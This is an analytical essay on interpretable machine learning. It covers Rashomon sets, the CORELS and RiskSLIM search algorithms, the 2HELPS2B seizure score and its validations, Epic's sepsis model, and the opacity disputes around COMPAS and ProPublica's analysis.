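Rudin goes further when she writes that very complex neural networks have made little progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". Noise limits how accurate any model can be, but it doesn't ensure that a readable model reaches that limit. The new networks for structured data now lead the benchmarks, although the best black box barely beat an additive model at predicting loan default. Her theory predicts a small gap on noisy data, and the evidence supports that more modest claim.

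### Where the theory stops

Rashomon sets can be tiny when there is little noise. Rudin and colleagues give the example of labels that a complicated function produces without randomness. The aircraft-wing measurements in the previous section come close to this, and the additive model did clearly worse on them. Low error also limits how much the good models' predictions can differ. Semenova and colleagues prove that, if e is the best model's error rate plus θ, the predictions differ on average in at most 2e(1 − e) + 2θ of the cases. With θ at 0.01, that limit is 43 percent when the best model is wrong 28 percent of the time, and 6 percent when it is wrong 1 percent of the time.

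Low noise doesn't always produce a trade-off, though. Almost any method can recognise the handwritten digits in a well-known test collection, because the digits look so different from one another.

Noise also helps explain why surrogate models often fail to match the black box they are meant to explain. A black box's outputs contain no randomness, so a simple model trained to copy them faces a noise-free problem and will usually fall short. The same simple model may still predict the real, noisy outcomes as well as the black box does. If a tree and an ensemble disagree about 100 people in 1,000 and each is right for 50 of them, the two are equally accurate, so the tree could replace the ensemble even though it explains it poorly.

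Very large samples also weaken the argument. With 100,000 test cases and the same 10 percent disagreement, the standard error falls from 1 point to 0.1, and with a million it falls to 0.03. The limit on the gap between performance on training cases and on new ones also shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training cases. A lender with millions of past loans can therefore fit a complex model reliably and detect its advantage, even though each loan is as unpredictable as before. The argument depends on the amount of noise relative to the amount of data. Rudin's examples mostly compare noisy problems with clean ones and provide less evidence about the effect of sample size.

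The assumption that each good model has a simple model close to it fails for raw pixels and text. No short list of rules about individual pixels comes close to a good image classifier. Rudin also places computer vision among the problems without noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. But a problem can have both pixel inputs and a noisy outcome, such as predicting from a scan whether a patient will develop cancer within five years.

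### Searching for the best rule list

Even where a good simple model exists, someone has to find it. The usual approach is to turn accuracy and simplicity into one number and look for the model that makes it smallest:

objective = share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

λ sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01 and size is the number of rules, an extra rule must reduce the error by more than one percentage point to justify adding it. Someone must choose λ by judging how much accuracy to give up for a shorter model. If λ is very small, the optimal rule list can be too long to read.

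Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built an algorithm called CORELS that minimises this objective for rule lists. It produced the Broward County list that Rudin compares with COMPAS, whose rules run in this order:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
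3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The size is three, because the last line is a default and doesn't count. The researchers trained on 6,217 people at a time, so with λ at 0.01 each rule would have to prevent more than 62 mistakes.

There are too many possible rule lists to check them all. With 100 candidate conditions, there are 970,200 ways to choose and order three of them, about 9 billion ways for five, and more than 10¹⁹ for ten. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and uses mathematical bounds to rule out most of them without evaluating each one, a method known as branch and bound.

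The central bound relies on the order of the rules. Once a rule has decided a case, later rules don't apply to it, so they can't correct a mistake made earlier in the list. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 34 percent of people, which gives an objective of 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. If another list begins with two rules that already misclassify 36 percent of all the people in the data, its objective will be at least 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38, however it continues. CORELS can therefore discard every list that starts with those two rules in that order, including 912,576 lists of five rules.

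The algorithm can eliminate more candidate lists by looking one step ahead. If the two rules misclassify 34.5 percent, their bound is 0.365, still below 0.37. But a third rule would raise the bound to at least 0.375, so the algorithm doesn't need to extend the list.

Other bounds follow from the price λ:

- **Length.** A list with no rules just predicts the commoner outcome, which is wrong at most half the time. With λ at 0.01, a list of more than 50 rules costs more than 0.5 in penalties alone, so it can't be the best.
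- **Coverage.** Each rule in the best list must decide at least a share λ of the cases. Deleting a rule that decides fewer would save more in penalties than it could add in mistakes.
- **Order.** Two beginnings with the same conditions in a different order decide the same people, so the algorithm keeps only the more accurate one. Three conditions have six orders, and five have 120. Angelino and colleagues report that they could not solve most problems of reasonable size without this step.
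- **Identical records.** If 100 people have identical records and 40 of them were arrested, every possible list misclassifies at least 40 of them. CORELS can count those mistakes in advance.

On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved that it was the best within about ten minutes. CART provides no such proof, so an analyst who gets an inaccurate tree doesn't know whether a better one exists. With CORELS, she knows that no list made from those candidate rules has a better objective on the training data. If the list is inaccurate, she can relax the constraints or try another kind of model.

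The guarantee doesn't rule out better results from another λ, other candidate rules or an additive model, and the best list on past cases may not be the best on future ones. Angelino and colleagues also warn against using such lists to make policy, because the rules don't describe causes and the objective gives equal weight to wrongly predicting an arrest and wrongly predicting none, although the two errors have different consequences.

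### Finding whole-number points

A scoring system poses a different search problem, because the algorithm has to choose a whole number of points for every input. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, set it out as follows. A person's score is s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d, where the x's are her recorded facts and the b's are the points. Her predicted risk is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Their method, RiskSLIM, looks for the points that minimise:

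(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of inputs with non-zero points)

Here yᵢ is +1 if person i had the outcome and −1 if not, and each b must be a whole number within a small range, such as −5 to 5. The first term is the loss used in ordinary logistic regression, which is largest for confident mistakes. For example, a score of 2 means a risk of 88 percent, and it adds 0.13 to the sum if the person had the outcome and 2.13 if she didn't. Like λ, C₀ sets how much fit the analyst will give up to remove one input.

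Rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression to whole numbers can produce a poor scoring system. If five inputs each have a coefficient of 0.4, they all round to zero, so a person with all five gets 0 points from them instead of 2. Multiplying the coefficients by some factor before rounding avoids this but can make the predicted risks wrong, and Ustun and Rudin found that such errors are hard to repair afterwards. Trying every combination is impractical, because twenty inputs whose coefficients can each take 11 values give about 7 × 10²⁰ scoring systems.

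RiskSLIM takes advantage of the shape of the loss, which forms a bowl when plotted against the points. A flat plane that touches the bowl from below never rises above it, so a computer can combine several such planes, called cuts, into a rough copy of the bowl that takes much less computation to work with. It finds the lowest point on the copy, adds a new cut there and repeats. Since the copy never rises above the true loss, its lowest point also gives a limit on how low any scoring system's loss could be. The search ends when the best system found so far reaches that limit. The algorithm needs the training data only when it makes a cut, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of records.

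With whole-number points, this standard method stalls because finding the lowest permitted spot on the copy gets harder with each new cut. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 records and 20 inputs, it stalled at the 86th round and still had a poor model after six hours. Ustun and Rudin changed the method to allow fractional points at first, which makes each step easy. If the answer has only whole numbers, the algorithm adds a cut. Otherwise, it divides the range of possible points in two and searches each part, discarding parts that can't contain the best system. On the same data, this version found a good scoring system in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours.

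Users can also add their own requirements, such as using at most five inputs, or including sex only if high blood pressure is also included. If the best system that meets the requirements is too inaccurate, users know that the requirements are the cause, provided that the search has finished and that accuracy on the training data carries over to new cases. In medicine, where experts have often chosen the points by hand, users can then tell whether a scoring system is inaccurate because the problem is hard or because the points were poorly chosen.

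### Listing every good model

Later algorithms made the search faster. FasterRisk, which produced the five-item loan score in the first section, builds the same kind of score as RiskSLIM. GOSDT, an algorithm for decision trees, found the seven-leaf FICO tree in 8.1 seconds. A refinement of GOSDT first trains a black-box model, a boosted ensemble, and then replaces it with a single tree that uses only tests found in the ensemble.

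Other researchers set out to find the whole Rashomon set instead of one best model. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS in this way. CORELS can discard any beginning whose bound exceeds the best objective, but a search for every good list can discard only those whose bound exceeds the best objective plus θ, so it has to examine more lists. According to Rudin and colleagues, TreeFARMS was the first algorithm to list all the good models in a class of any real complexity, sparse decision trees, and similar methods now exist for additive models and scoring systems. These methods take far longer than a search for one model, but they handle most problems of reasonable size in minutes. When a set is too large to list, they sample from it or describe it in another way.

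These methods also let researchers test Rudin's complaint about CART. CART's trees were rarely in the complete set of good sparse trees, even when researchers trained CART repeatedly on different samples of the data.

Rudin and colleagues value the full set of good models mainly because experts are seldom satisfied with the first one they see. A doctor may notice that a model's predicted risk falls as a dangerous symptom gets worse. The analyst can then filter out every model in the set that behaves this way. With a standard algorithm, she would have to add a constraint and run the search again, and the new model might have another flaw. For the COMPAS data, an interactive display lets users browse 1,365 good trees.

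### Is the choice between good models arbitrary?

The Rashomon effect also supports an objection to relying on any single model. If two equally accurate models disagree about 100 people in 1,000, the choice between them decides what happens to those 100, and accuracy is no basis for that choice. A person refused a loan could fairly ask why the bank didn't use an equally accurate model that would have approved her. Researchers call this kind of disagreement between models predictive multiplicity. Rudin and colleagues cite a study of medical imaging and other large applications in which changing only the random numbers used to start training could dramatically alter a model's behaviour.

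The reasons given for a decision can also change from one good model to another. The applicant in the first section would be given her balances as a reason under the rule list but not under the point score. An input's presence in one good model doesn't show that it matters in the world, because other models may be just as good without it. Rudin and colleagues propose measuring an input's importance across all the good models, and across many resampled versions of the data, before drawing any conclusion about it.

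Rudin replies, as she did about unstable decision trees, that having many good models lets people choose among them. A court could choose the fairest of the accurate models, and a hospital the one that best fits medical knowledge, without losing accuracy. A regulator could check a company's claim that no fairer model would predict as well. Black boxes come from Rashomon sets too, so a company that trains just one has also chosen from many good models, but without looking at the others.

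This is a good answer for the institution that has to pick a model, but only a partial one for the applicant. Requirements such as fairness narrow the set but usually leave many models in it. Experts at two hospitals may reasonably choose different models, and the same patient could then be rated high-risk at one hospital and low-risk at the other. A bank could also pick whichever accurate model earns it the most. Rudin can't easily play down the disagreement between models, because her explanation for why simple models succeed depends on there being many different good models.

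With the full set of good models, a bank could count how many would reject the applicant. If nearly all of them would, the decision doesn't depend much on which model the bank chose. If only half would, her record doesn't clearly support either decision, and the bank could pass her case to a loan officer.

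## What do clinical point scores show about simple models in medicine?

Doctors used scoring systems long before computers could search for the best one. In 1953 the anaesthetist Virginia Apgar published a score for newborn babies that gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour. She chose the signs and the points from experience, and hospitals around the world still use the score. William Knaus and colleagues introduced APACHE, a score for intensive care, in 1981. For the original version, a panel of clinicians chose the measurements and the points for each abnormal value.

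Anyone can see what has changed between versions of the CHADS2 score and argue about it. Published in 2001, CHADS2 estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and 2 for an earlier stroke. A woman of 76 with high blood pressure and diabetes scores 3. The 2010 successor, CHA2DS2-VASc, doubles the points for her age and adds 1 for being female, so she scores 5. European guidelines dropped the point for sex in 2024, so she now scores 4 in Europe.

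In the other traditional method, an analyst fits a logistic regression to data, picks the inputs to keep and rounds their coefficients to whole numbers. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, give SAPS II, a score that predicts the risk of death in intensive care, as an example. They point out that neither traditional method guarantees that the predicted risks will match the real ones. They built their own score, 2HELPS2B, with RiskSLIM, the search algorithm described in the previous section.

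### A seizure score worked through

Critically ill patients often have seizures with no visible signs. Doctors detect them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Continuous monitoring can last for days and requires scarce machines and specialists, so hospitals have to decide which patients need it and for how long.

Struck and colleagues used 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients at three American hospitals. They limited RiskSLIM to six items, and it produced this score:

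| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic activity that resemble a seizure | 2 |
| Repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 |
| A previous seizure, recent or long ago | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| Any repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |

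The name is a memory aid. "2H" stands for two hertz, for example, and "2B" for the bursts that earn two points.

Suppose a patient has had a brain haemorrhage and her right arm has been twitching, which suggests a recent seizure. Her first hour of EEG shows a slow repeating pattern on one side. The twitching and the pattern each add one point to her score. The published risks fit the formula 1/(1 + e³⁻ˢ), where s is the total, so 2 points mean a 27 percent risk of a seizure during monitoring. If her family explains that the twitch is an old tremor, her doctor can subtract one point and get a risk of 12 percent. Rudin argues that a black box makes this kind of correction difficult.

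### What whole numbers cost

The score's AUC was 0.819. Struck and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the share of patients who have seizures. AUC depends only on how the score ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk would not change it. But a doctor who stops monitoring patients when their risk is below 5 percent needs the predicted percentage to be accurate.

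Under the same size limit and with whole-number points, a conventional logistic regression ranked patients just as well as 2HELPS2B, with an AUC of 0.821, but its average calibration error was 8.9 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for 2HELPS2B. Without rounding and with 21 inputs, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.837 and a calibration error of 2.0 points. The optimized score was therefore slightly less accurate than the unrounded model, but a doctor can add it up from memory, and it avoided most of the calibration error that ordinary rounding caused.

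In the point score, each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by the same factor, about 2.7, but the data don't follow that pattern exactly. The last column of the table comes from a later study of different patients.

| Total points | Predicted risk | Actual risk, original patients | Actual risk, later patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
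| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 | 88% | 84% | 93% (5 or more) |
| 6 | over 95% | 92% | |

The score understates the risk by seven percentage points in both groups for patients with 2 points. Shifting the whole formula to correct this would raise the prediction at 0 points to 6.5 percent, more than twice the rate in the original patients, over half of whom scored 0. A hospital could print the actual rates beside the totals instead.

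Struck and colleagues compared 2HELPS2B only with forms of logistic regression, so their study doesn't show whether a black-box model, such as boosted trees or a neural network, would have predicted seizures better from the same findings.

### Other hospitals, other patients

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of the score on the later patients, 2,111 people at six centres in the United States and Belgium. The AUC was 0.804 and the calibration error was 4.0 points, within the preset limit of 5. The test was fairly demanding because 22 percent of these patients had seizures, compared with about 13 percent of the original recordings. But several of the score's inventors ran the test, and it included only patients whose doctors had already ordered an EEG.

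The study also used the score to create a rule for how long to monitor patients. Based on only the first hour of EEG, the rule recommends no further monitoring for patients with 0 points, 12 hours in total for those with 1, and at least 24 hours for those with 2 or more. The researchers estimated that it would miss a seizure in 3 to 4 percent of patients in each group, which was within their limit of 5 percent. A hospital that wanted to stay below 2 percent would need about 3 hours for patients with 0 points and 29 for those with 1. The score makes the tradeoff between monitoring time and missed seizures visible, but the data can't determine how many missed seizures are acceptable.

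Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, who had no part in the original study, later tested the score in Taiwan in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (2025). They applied it to short recordings, mostly of 20 to 30 minutes. The share followed by a seizure rose from 12 percent at 1 point to 100 percent at 4 or more, although only five recordings scored that high. None of the 86 recordings followed by a seizure within a day scored 0. However, the study counted only seizures that staff noticed, and silent seizures are the main reason for monitoring.

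### Did hospitals monitor less?

*Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, a university news article by Kingery, reports that a year of using the score at two hospitals cut monitoring time per patient by 63.6 percent, allowed nearly three times as many patients to be monitored and saved $6.1 million. The article cites no study for these results. The first two may be a single finding, since a hospital that spends 36.4 percent as long on each patient has time to monitor 2.7 times as many.

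Published studies found smaller changes. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added the score and its recommended duration to EEG reports at the University of Texas Medical Branch. Their paper, *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, compared the next four months with the two months before.

| Total points | Average before | Average after | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
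| 0 | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 | 27.6 hours | 22 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 30.8 hours | 26 hours | 24 hours |

The reported reduction was 22.5 percent, short of the goal of 30, and the averages in the table imply only 15 to 20 percent. Doctors still monitored patients with 0 points for 16 times as long as the rule advises. Some doctors had good reasons. Many of the longest recordings were of patients with brain damage after cardiac arrest, whose doctors may have wanted the EEG to judge the chances of recovery rather than to look for seizures.

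Shorter monitoring is an improvement only if it doesn't miss treatable seizures. *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU* (Whalen, Aseem and colleagues, 2022) found that monitoring time fell in every risk group after doctors at the University of North Carolina began discussing the score daily. Seizure detection stayed the same in the low- and medium-risk groups but dropped markedly in the high-risk group, which had too few patients to tell whether the drop was due to chance. Duke University's *A Tool That Helps Predict a Brain-Damaging Seizure* (2025) reports that a later study from North Carolina found more efficient monitoring with no loss in the ability to predict seizures, but gives no separate result for high-risk patients.

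Brandon Westover, one of the score's inventors, estimates in the same article that at least 90 percent of hospitals with EEG services in intensive care use it. This is an expert's impression, not a survey result, and recent data from Boston, where Westover works, fit it poorly. In *Electroencephalogram Monitoring in Critical Care*, Tăuțan, Sarami and colleagues (2026), including Westover, studied 34,773 patients at three teaching hospitals in the area between 2009 and 2024. The median length of monitoring stayed about the same throughout, although the score appeared in 2017. Patients with no seizures or repeating patterns still had a median of 17 to 18 hours. Some of them would have scored above 0 because of an earlier seizure, and others were having an EEG for different reasons, so the study doesn't measure how often doctors follow the rule, but it does make a large general reduction in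 monitoring time hard to believe.

None of these studies shows that the score saves lives. A Swiss trial described in *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* assigned 364 patients to either at least 30 hours of continuous EEG or two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more abnormal activity, but about the same number of patients in each group had died after six months. Detecting more seizures may therefore not reduce deaths, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

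Rudin says in the Duke article that no model for this task existed before. Any gain for hospitals is therefore relative to having no model, and a black box might have brought the same gain if doctors had been willing to use it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Supporters of simple scores often contrast them with a model sold by Epic Systems, whose software many American hospitals use for medical records. The model was meant to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published a thorough test.

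*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert level examined, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Epic overhauled the model in 2022, so these figures describe the original version.

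The seizure score's AUC of 0.80 and the sepsis model's 0.63 come from tasks too different to show that simple models perform better. Doctors use 2HELPS2B for patients they already suspect of having seizures, and it relies on findings that a specialist has identified in an EEG. The Epic model used routine records to screen everyone in the hospital for sepsis, a condition whose definition doctors dispute. The seizure score's inventors also led its main validation, while Epic's critics led the sepsis model's validation.

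The Epic model wasn't especially complex either. It was a penalized logistic regression, a weighted sum of the same general kind as a point score, so its failure isn't evidence that complexity harms accuracy. It was a black box mainly because Epic kept its details secret. Researchers could still test it in Michigan because they needed only the model's outputs and the patients' outcomes. But the secrecy made it harder for hospitals to check beforehand whether the model's inputs made sense for their patients, or to find out why it failed.

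*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six ways of predicting which hospital patients would soon deteriorate. The National Early Warning Score, a point score that British doctors designed for nurses to add up by hand, had an AUC of about 0.83. That was slightly better than Epic's proprietary deterioration index, at about 0.81, but well below eCART, which uses boosted trees and reached about 0.90. Some of the researchers had developed eCART, so the result calls for caution, but the gap is much larger than most of those in the section on accuracy. The study doesn't show whether an optimized score or an additive model would have closed it.

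### Somebody has to read the waves first

A point score can't use an EEG trace, an X-ray or a doctor's notes directly. A person first has to turn them into yes-or-no findings, and in 2HELPS2B most of the predictive information comes from the findings a person reads from the EEG. *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients* reports an AUC of 0.65 for clinical facts alone, 0.82 for EEG findings alone and 0.81 for the score.

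The people who coded the original recordings had to complete a training module and pass an exam. Struck and colleagues advise hospitals to train their own EEG readers in the same terminology. Without that training, a doctor can check the addition in seconds but can't check whether the trace contains a burst worth two points. She is in the same position as the loan applicant whose score depends on an external risk estimate.

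Rudin's group has also developed a model, different in kind from a scorecard, that reads EEG patterns and shows its reasoning. Duke University's *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives* (2024) reports that it nearly doubled medical professionals' accuracy. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), who share Rudin's view, concede in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* that scores simple enough to work out by hand may not be accurate on complex data such as scans and gene measurements.

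### What long use proves

Decades of use show that doctors will adopt simple point scores and that hospitals can run them without special software. This is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because a score can become routine without anyone testing it properly. *Prediction Models for Cardiovascular Disease Risk in the General Population* (Damen et al., 2016) found 363 models. Only 36 percent had been tested on new groups of people, and only 19 percent had been tested this way by independent researchers. Many of these models were equations rather than point scores, but being a short list of points does not make a model more likely to be tested.

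Accurate scores also go out of date. EuroSCORE, introduced in 1999, adds points to estimate the risk of dying after heart surgery. In *EuroSCORE II*, Nashef and colleagues (2012) report that when they applied the original score to operations performed in 2010, it predicted that 5.8 percent of patients would die, but only 3.9 percent did. Surgeons could not have found this error by reading the score, because the points still looked sensible. They had to compare predictions with deaths, which they could equally have done with a black-box model.

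Readers can catch a different kind of error, but it may take them years. An American calculator introduced in 2007 estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean, and gave lower chances to Black and Hispanic women. A heart failure score added three points of risk for any patient who was not Black, which could make Black patients seem less in need of care. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) criticised both in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, and in 2021 researchers replaced the birth calculator with one that ignores race. Critics could identify exactly what to remove because the race terms were public, but many doctors went on using the birth calculator during the 14 years when they could see its race term.

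Doctors can also trust a familiar score without knowing what it means. Valaparla and colleagues class a total of 2 as low risk, although the validation study they cite puts it in the high-risk group, with a predicted risk of 27 percent. They still recommended the correct 24 hours of monitoring, so the label may have done no harm there, but a doctor who read only "low risk" could reasonably stop monitoring early. In October 2026, Roosemberg, Bolaños and colleagues tested whether the score could predict if unconscious patients would improve, which it was never designed to do (*Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*). Four of the nine patients with 2 or more points did not improve, compared with one of the other 24. The researchers warn that this is far too little evidence to guide care, and doctors need to know that because a score they have memorized is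 easy to use for a new purpose.

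## Is a public-sector algorithm opaque because it is complex or because it is secret?

The Epic sepsis model was hard to inspect because its owner kept the details secret, not because the arithmetic was difficult. Rudin treats secrecy and complexity as separate causes of opacity, though a model can have both. The sociologist Jenna Burrell had drawn a similar distinction in 2016, and she also included the reader's lack of technical knowledge, since someone with no training in statistics or programming may be unable to follow even a short published formula.

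| Cause of opacity | Remedy | What the remedy leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Publish the formula | The formula may be too complicated to follow |
| Complexity | Use a simpler model | The owner may keep the simpler model secret |
| Reader's lack of training | Teach the reader, or give her an expert | Experts can't read what they can't see, or follow what nobody can follow |

If the bank in the first section published its ensemble of 100 trees, the model would no longer be secret, but the applicant would have up to 700 tests to read. Publication would still help her, because people who have a complicated public model know which inputs it uses, as Rudin points out, and can analyse its parts. They may not even be able to run a test case on a simple model that is kept secret.

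Public agencies often have a choice of tools. According to *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner et al., 2020), some American states built their own tools for parole decisions, some use transparent arithmetic scores, and others buy commercial products such as COMPAS. The Appeal notes that even for the most secret tools, the questionnaires and training manuals are freely available. Vendors mainly hide how the answers are turned into a score.

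### What outsiders know about COMPAS

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, now trades as equivant and publishes a guide for the officials who use the score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduce the guide's formula for the risk of a violent offence:

violent score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

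The weights, w₁ to w₅, are secret. The last three inputs are subscales, each calculated from 5 to 12 answers. The guide lists those answers but doesn't explain how to combine them. The software then turns the total into a grade from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population.

Rudin classes COMPAS as proprietary but not complicated, because anyone who had the weights and the subscale rules could work out a score with a calculator. Rudin and colleagues nevertheless call it complicated, because its questionnaire has up to 137 items. Both descriptions are fair, since the first refers to the formula, which is short, and the second to the length of the questionnaire.

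### How many forms contain a mistake?

The length of the form matters because each answer could be entered wrong. Rudin cites Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. Rodriguez had found a wrong answer on his form, but without knowing the weights, he couldn't show how much it had raised his score.

If each of the 130 answers on a form has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 73 percent of forms contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Only about 37 percent contain two or more, so Rudin and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that this error rate could put multiple wrong entries on almost every person's form.

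A larger problem with the calculation is that most of the answers don't enter the risk score. The company equivant states in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and that the risk score has "six inputs only". Rudin, Wang and Coker accept in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the violent score uses at most 26 of the items. The company presumably counted each subscale as one input, although its published formula has only five.

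| Answers that can affect the score | Forms with at least one mistake |
|---|---|
| 6 | 6% |
| 26 | 23% |
| 130 | 73% |
| 137 | 75% |

Even in the row for 26 answers, which is the fairest to COMPAS, 23 percent of forms would contain at least one mistake. But the 1 percent error rate is an assumption, and many mistakes would be too small to change anyone's grade. Mistakes also tend to cluster because some clerks are more careless than others, so the same number of mistakes would affect fewer forms.

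A shorter form gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes, and a published formula lets people show how a mistake harmed them, but neither rules out mistakes. Rudin and colleagues describe a California defendant with a long record who was released before trial because someone had mistyped a criminal history entry into a very simple scoring system, and who then murdered a bystander.

### ProPublica's regression and the missing age curve

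In 2016 ProPublica used a public records request to obtain COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Anyone with the scores and the outcomes can check this finding without knowing the formula.

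People disagree about what such a gap means. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argue in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that a fair test of bias is whether a given score means the same thing for both groups. COMPAS did fairly well by that standard, since police later re-arrested 73 percent of the white defendants and 75 percent of the Black defendants it had rated high risk. Rudin and colleagues add that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

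ProPublica's other finding depends on a regression covering 6,172 defendants. It used race, sex, previous offences, type of charge, later reoffending and three age bands to predict who would get a medium or high rating. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get one. That figure holds only for a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no previous offences and does not reoffend. ProPublica's coefficients give him a 17.9 percent chance of a medium or high rating if he is white and 25.9 percent if he is Black. For a man under 25 who is otherwise the same, the chances are 44.6 and 56.4 percent, which makes the Black defendant 27 percent more likely to get such a rating.

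ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that race is not one of the COMPAS questions. The dispute is therefore about whether other answers act as proxies for race, even after accounting for age and criminal record. Rudin's argument about surrogate models implies that a regression fitted to the scores can't settle this.

Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to recover the part of the COMPAS score that depends on age. They assumed that the score is a sum of separate terms and that only the two age terms can lower it. The lowest score at each age should then belong to people with no criminal record and nothing else that adds risk. If so, the bottom edge of a plot of scores against age shows the effect of age alone.

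The guide's formula implies that the edge is straight, but in the data it bends. In their reconstruction, the violent score falls by 0.205 points a year until a defendant is almost 22, then by 0.070 a year until about 34, and more slowly after that. Age alone therefore accounts for a 0.92-point difference between an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old, nearly as much as the 1.09 points between a 25-year-old and a 45-year-old. ProPublica's regression puts the 18-year-old and the 24-year-old in the same age band. Black defendants in the Broward data are younger on average, so the regression may attribute some of the effect of age to race.

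The researchers then subtracted the age curve and tried to predict what was left from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of boosted trees only slightly, from 0.521 to 0.506 for the general score and from 0.452 to 0.443 for the violent one. The researchers hypothesize that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

This is good evidence that ProPublica's inference was unsafe, but it doesn't rule out racial bias in COMPAS. The researchers had none of the 22 answers about work, education and drugs, which are the most likely stand-ins for race. They fitted each age curve to 100 people or fewer. Criminal history explained little of the part of the score that age didn't, so most of that part is still unexplained.

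Some people with long records had the lowest possible score for violent recidivism, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges. Either a clerk's mistake or an error in the research data could explain such a score. ProPublica had matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75 percent of a sample of 400 cases. If the formula were published, anyone could recalculate the score to check whether a mistake explained it.

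### The vendor's answer

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* had already called the news organisation's regressions misspecified. The company could have settled that point by publishing the correct specification. In its 2020 reply to Rudin, Wang and Coker, as quoted in their rejoinder, Northpointe called the guide's formula "clearly informal" and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that they were right about the bend.

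Northpointe's objection about criminal history was stronger. COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When they recounted, they found a somewhat clearer link between criminal history and the general score, which casts doubt on their earlier suggestion that the score barely depends on a person's record. A published definition would have prevented this error, which was corrected only after a public dispute with the vendor.

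The company also said that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. If so, COMPAS is a black box to only some people. Rudin and colleagues reply that the person being scored does not have this access.

### What Loomis could and couldn't check

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge, who had a COMPAS report rating Loomis high risk, sentenced him to six years' confinement and five years' supervision. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't check the score's accuracy because its formula was a trade secret.

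The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument in 2016, by seven votes to none according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, so he could check the 21 questions and answers in it, such as the entry for 12 previous arrests, and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. The court also ruled that the score can't be the deciding factor in whether someone is safe to supervise in the community, and that reports must warn judges that the weights are secret.

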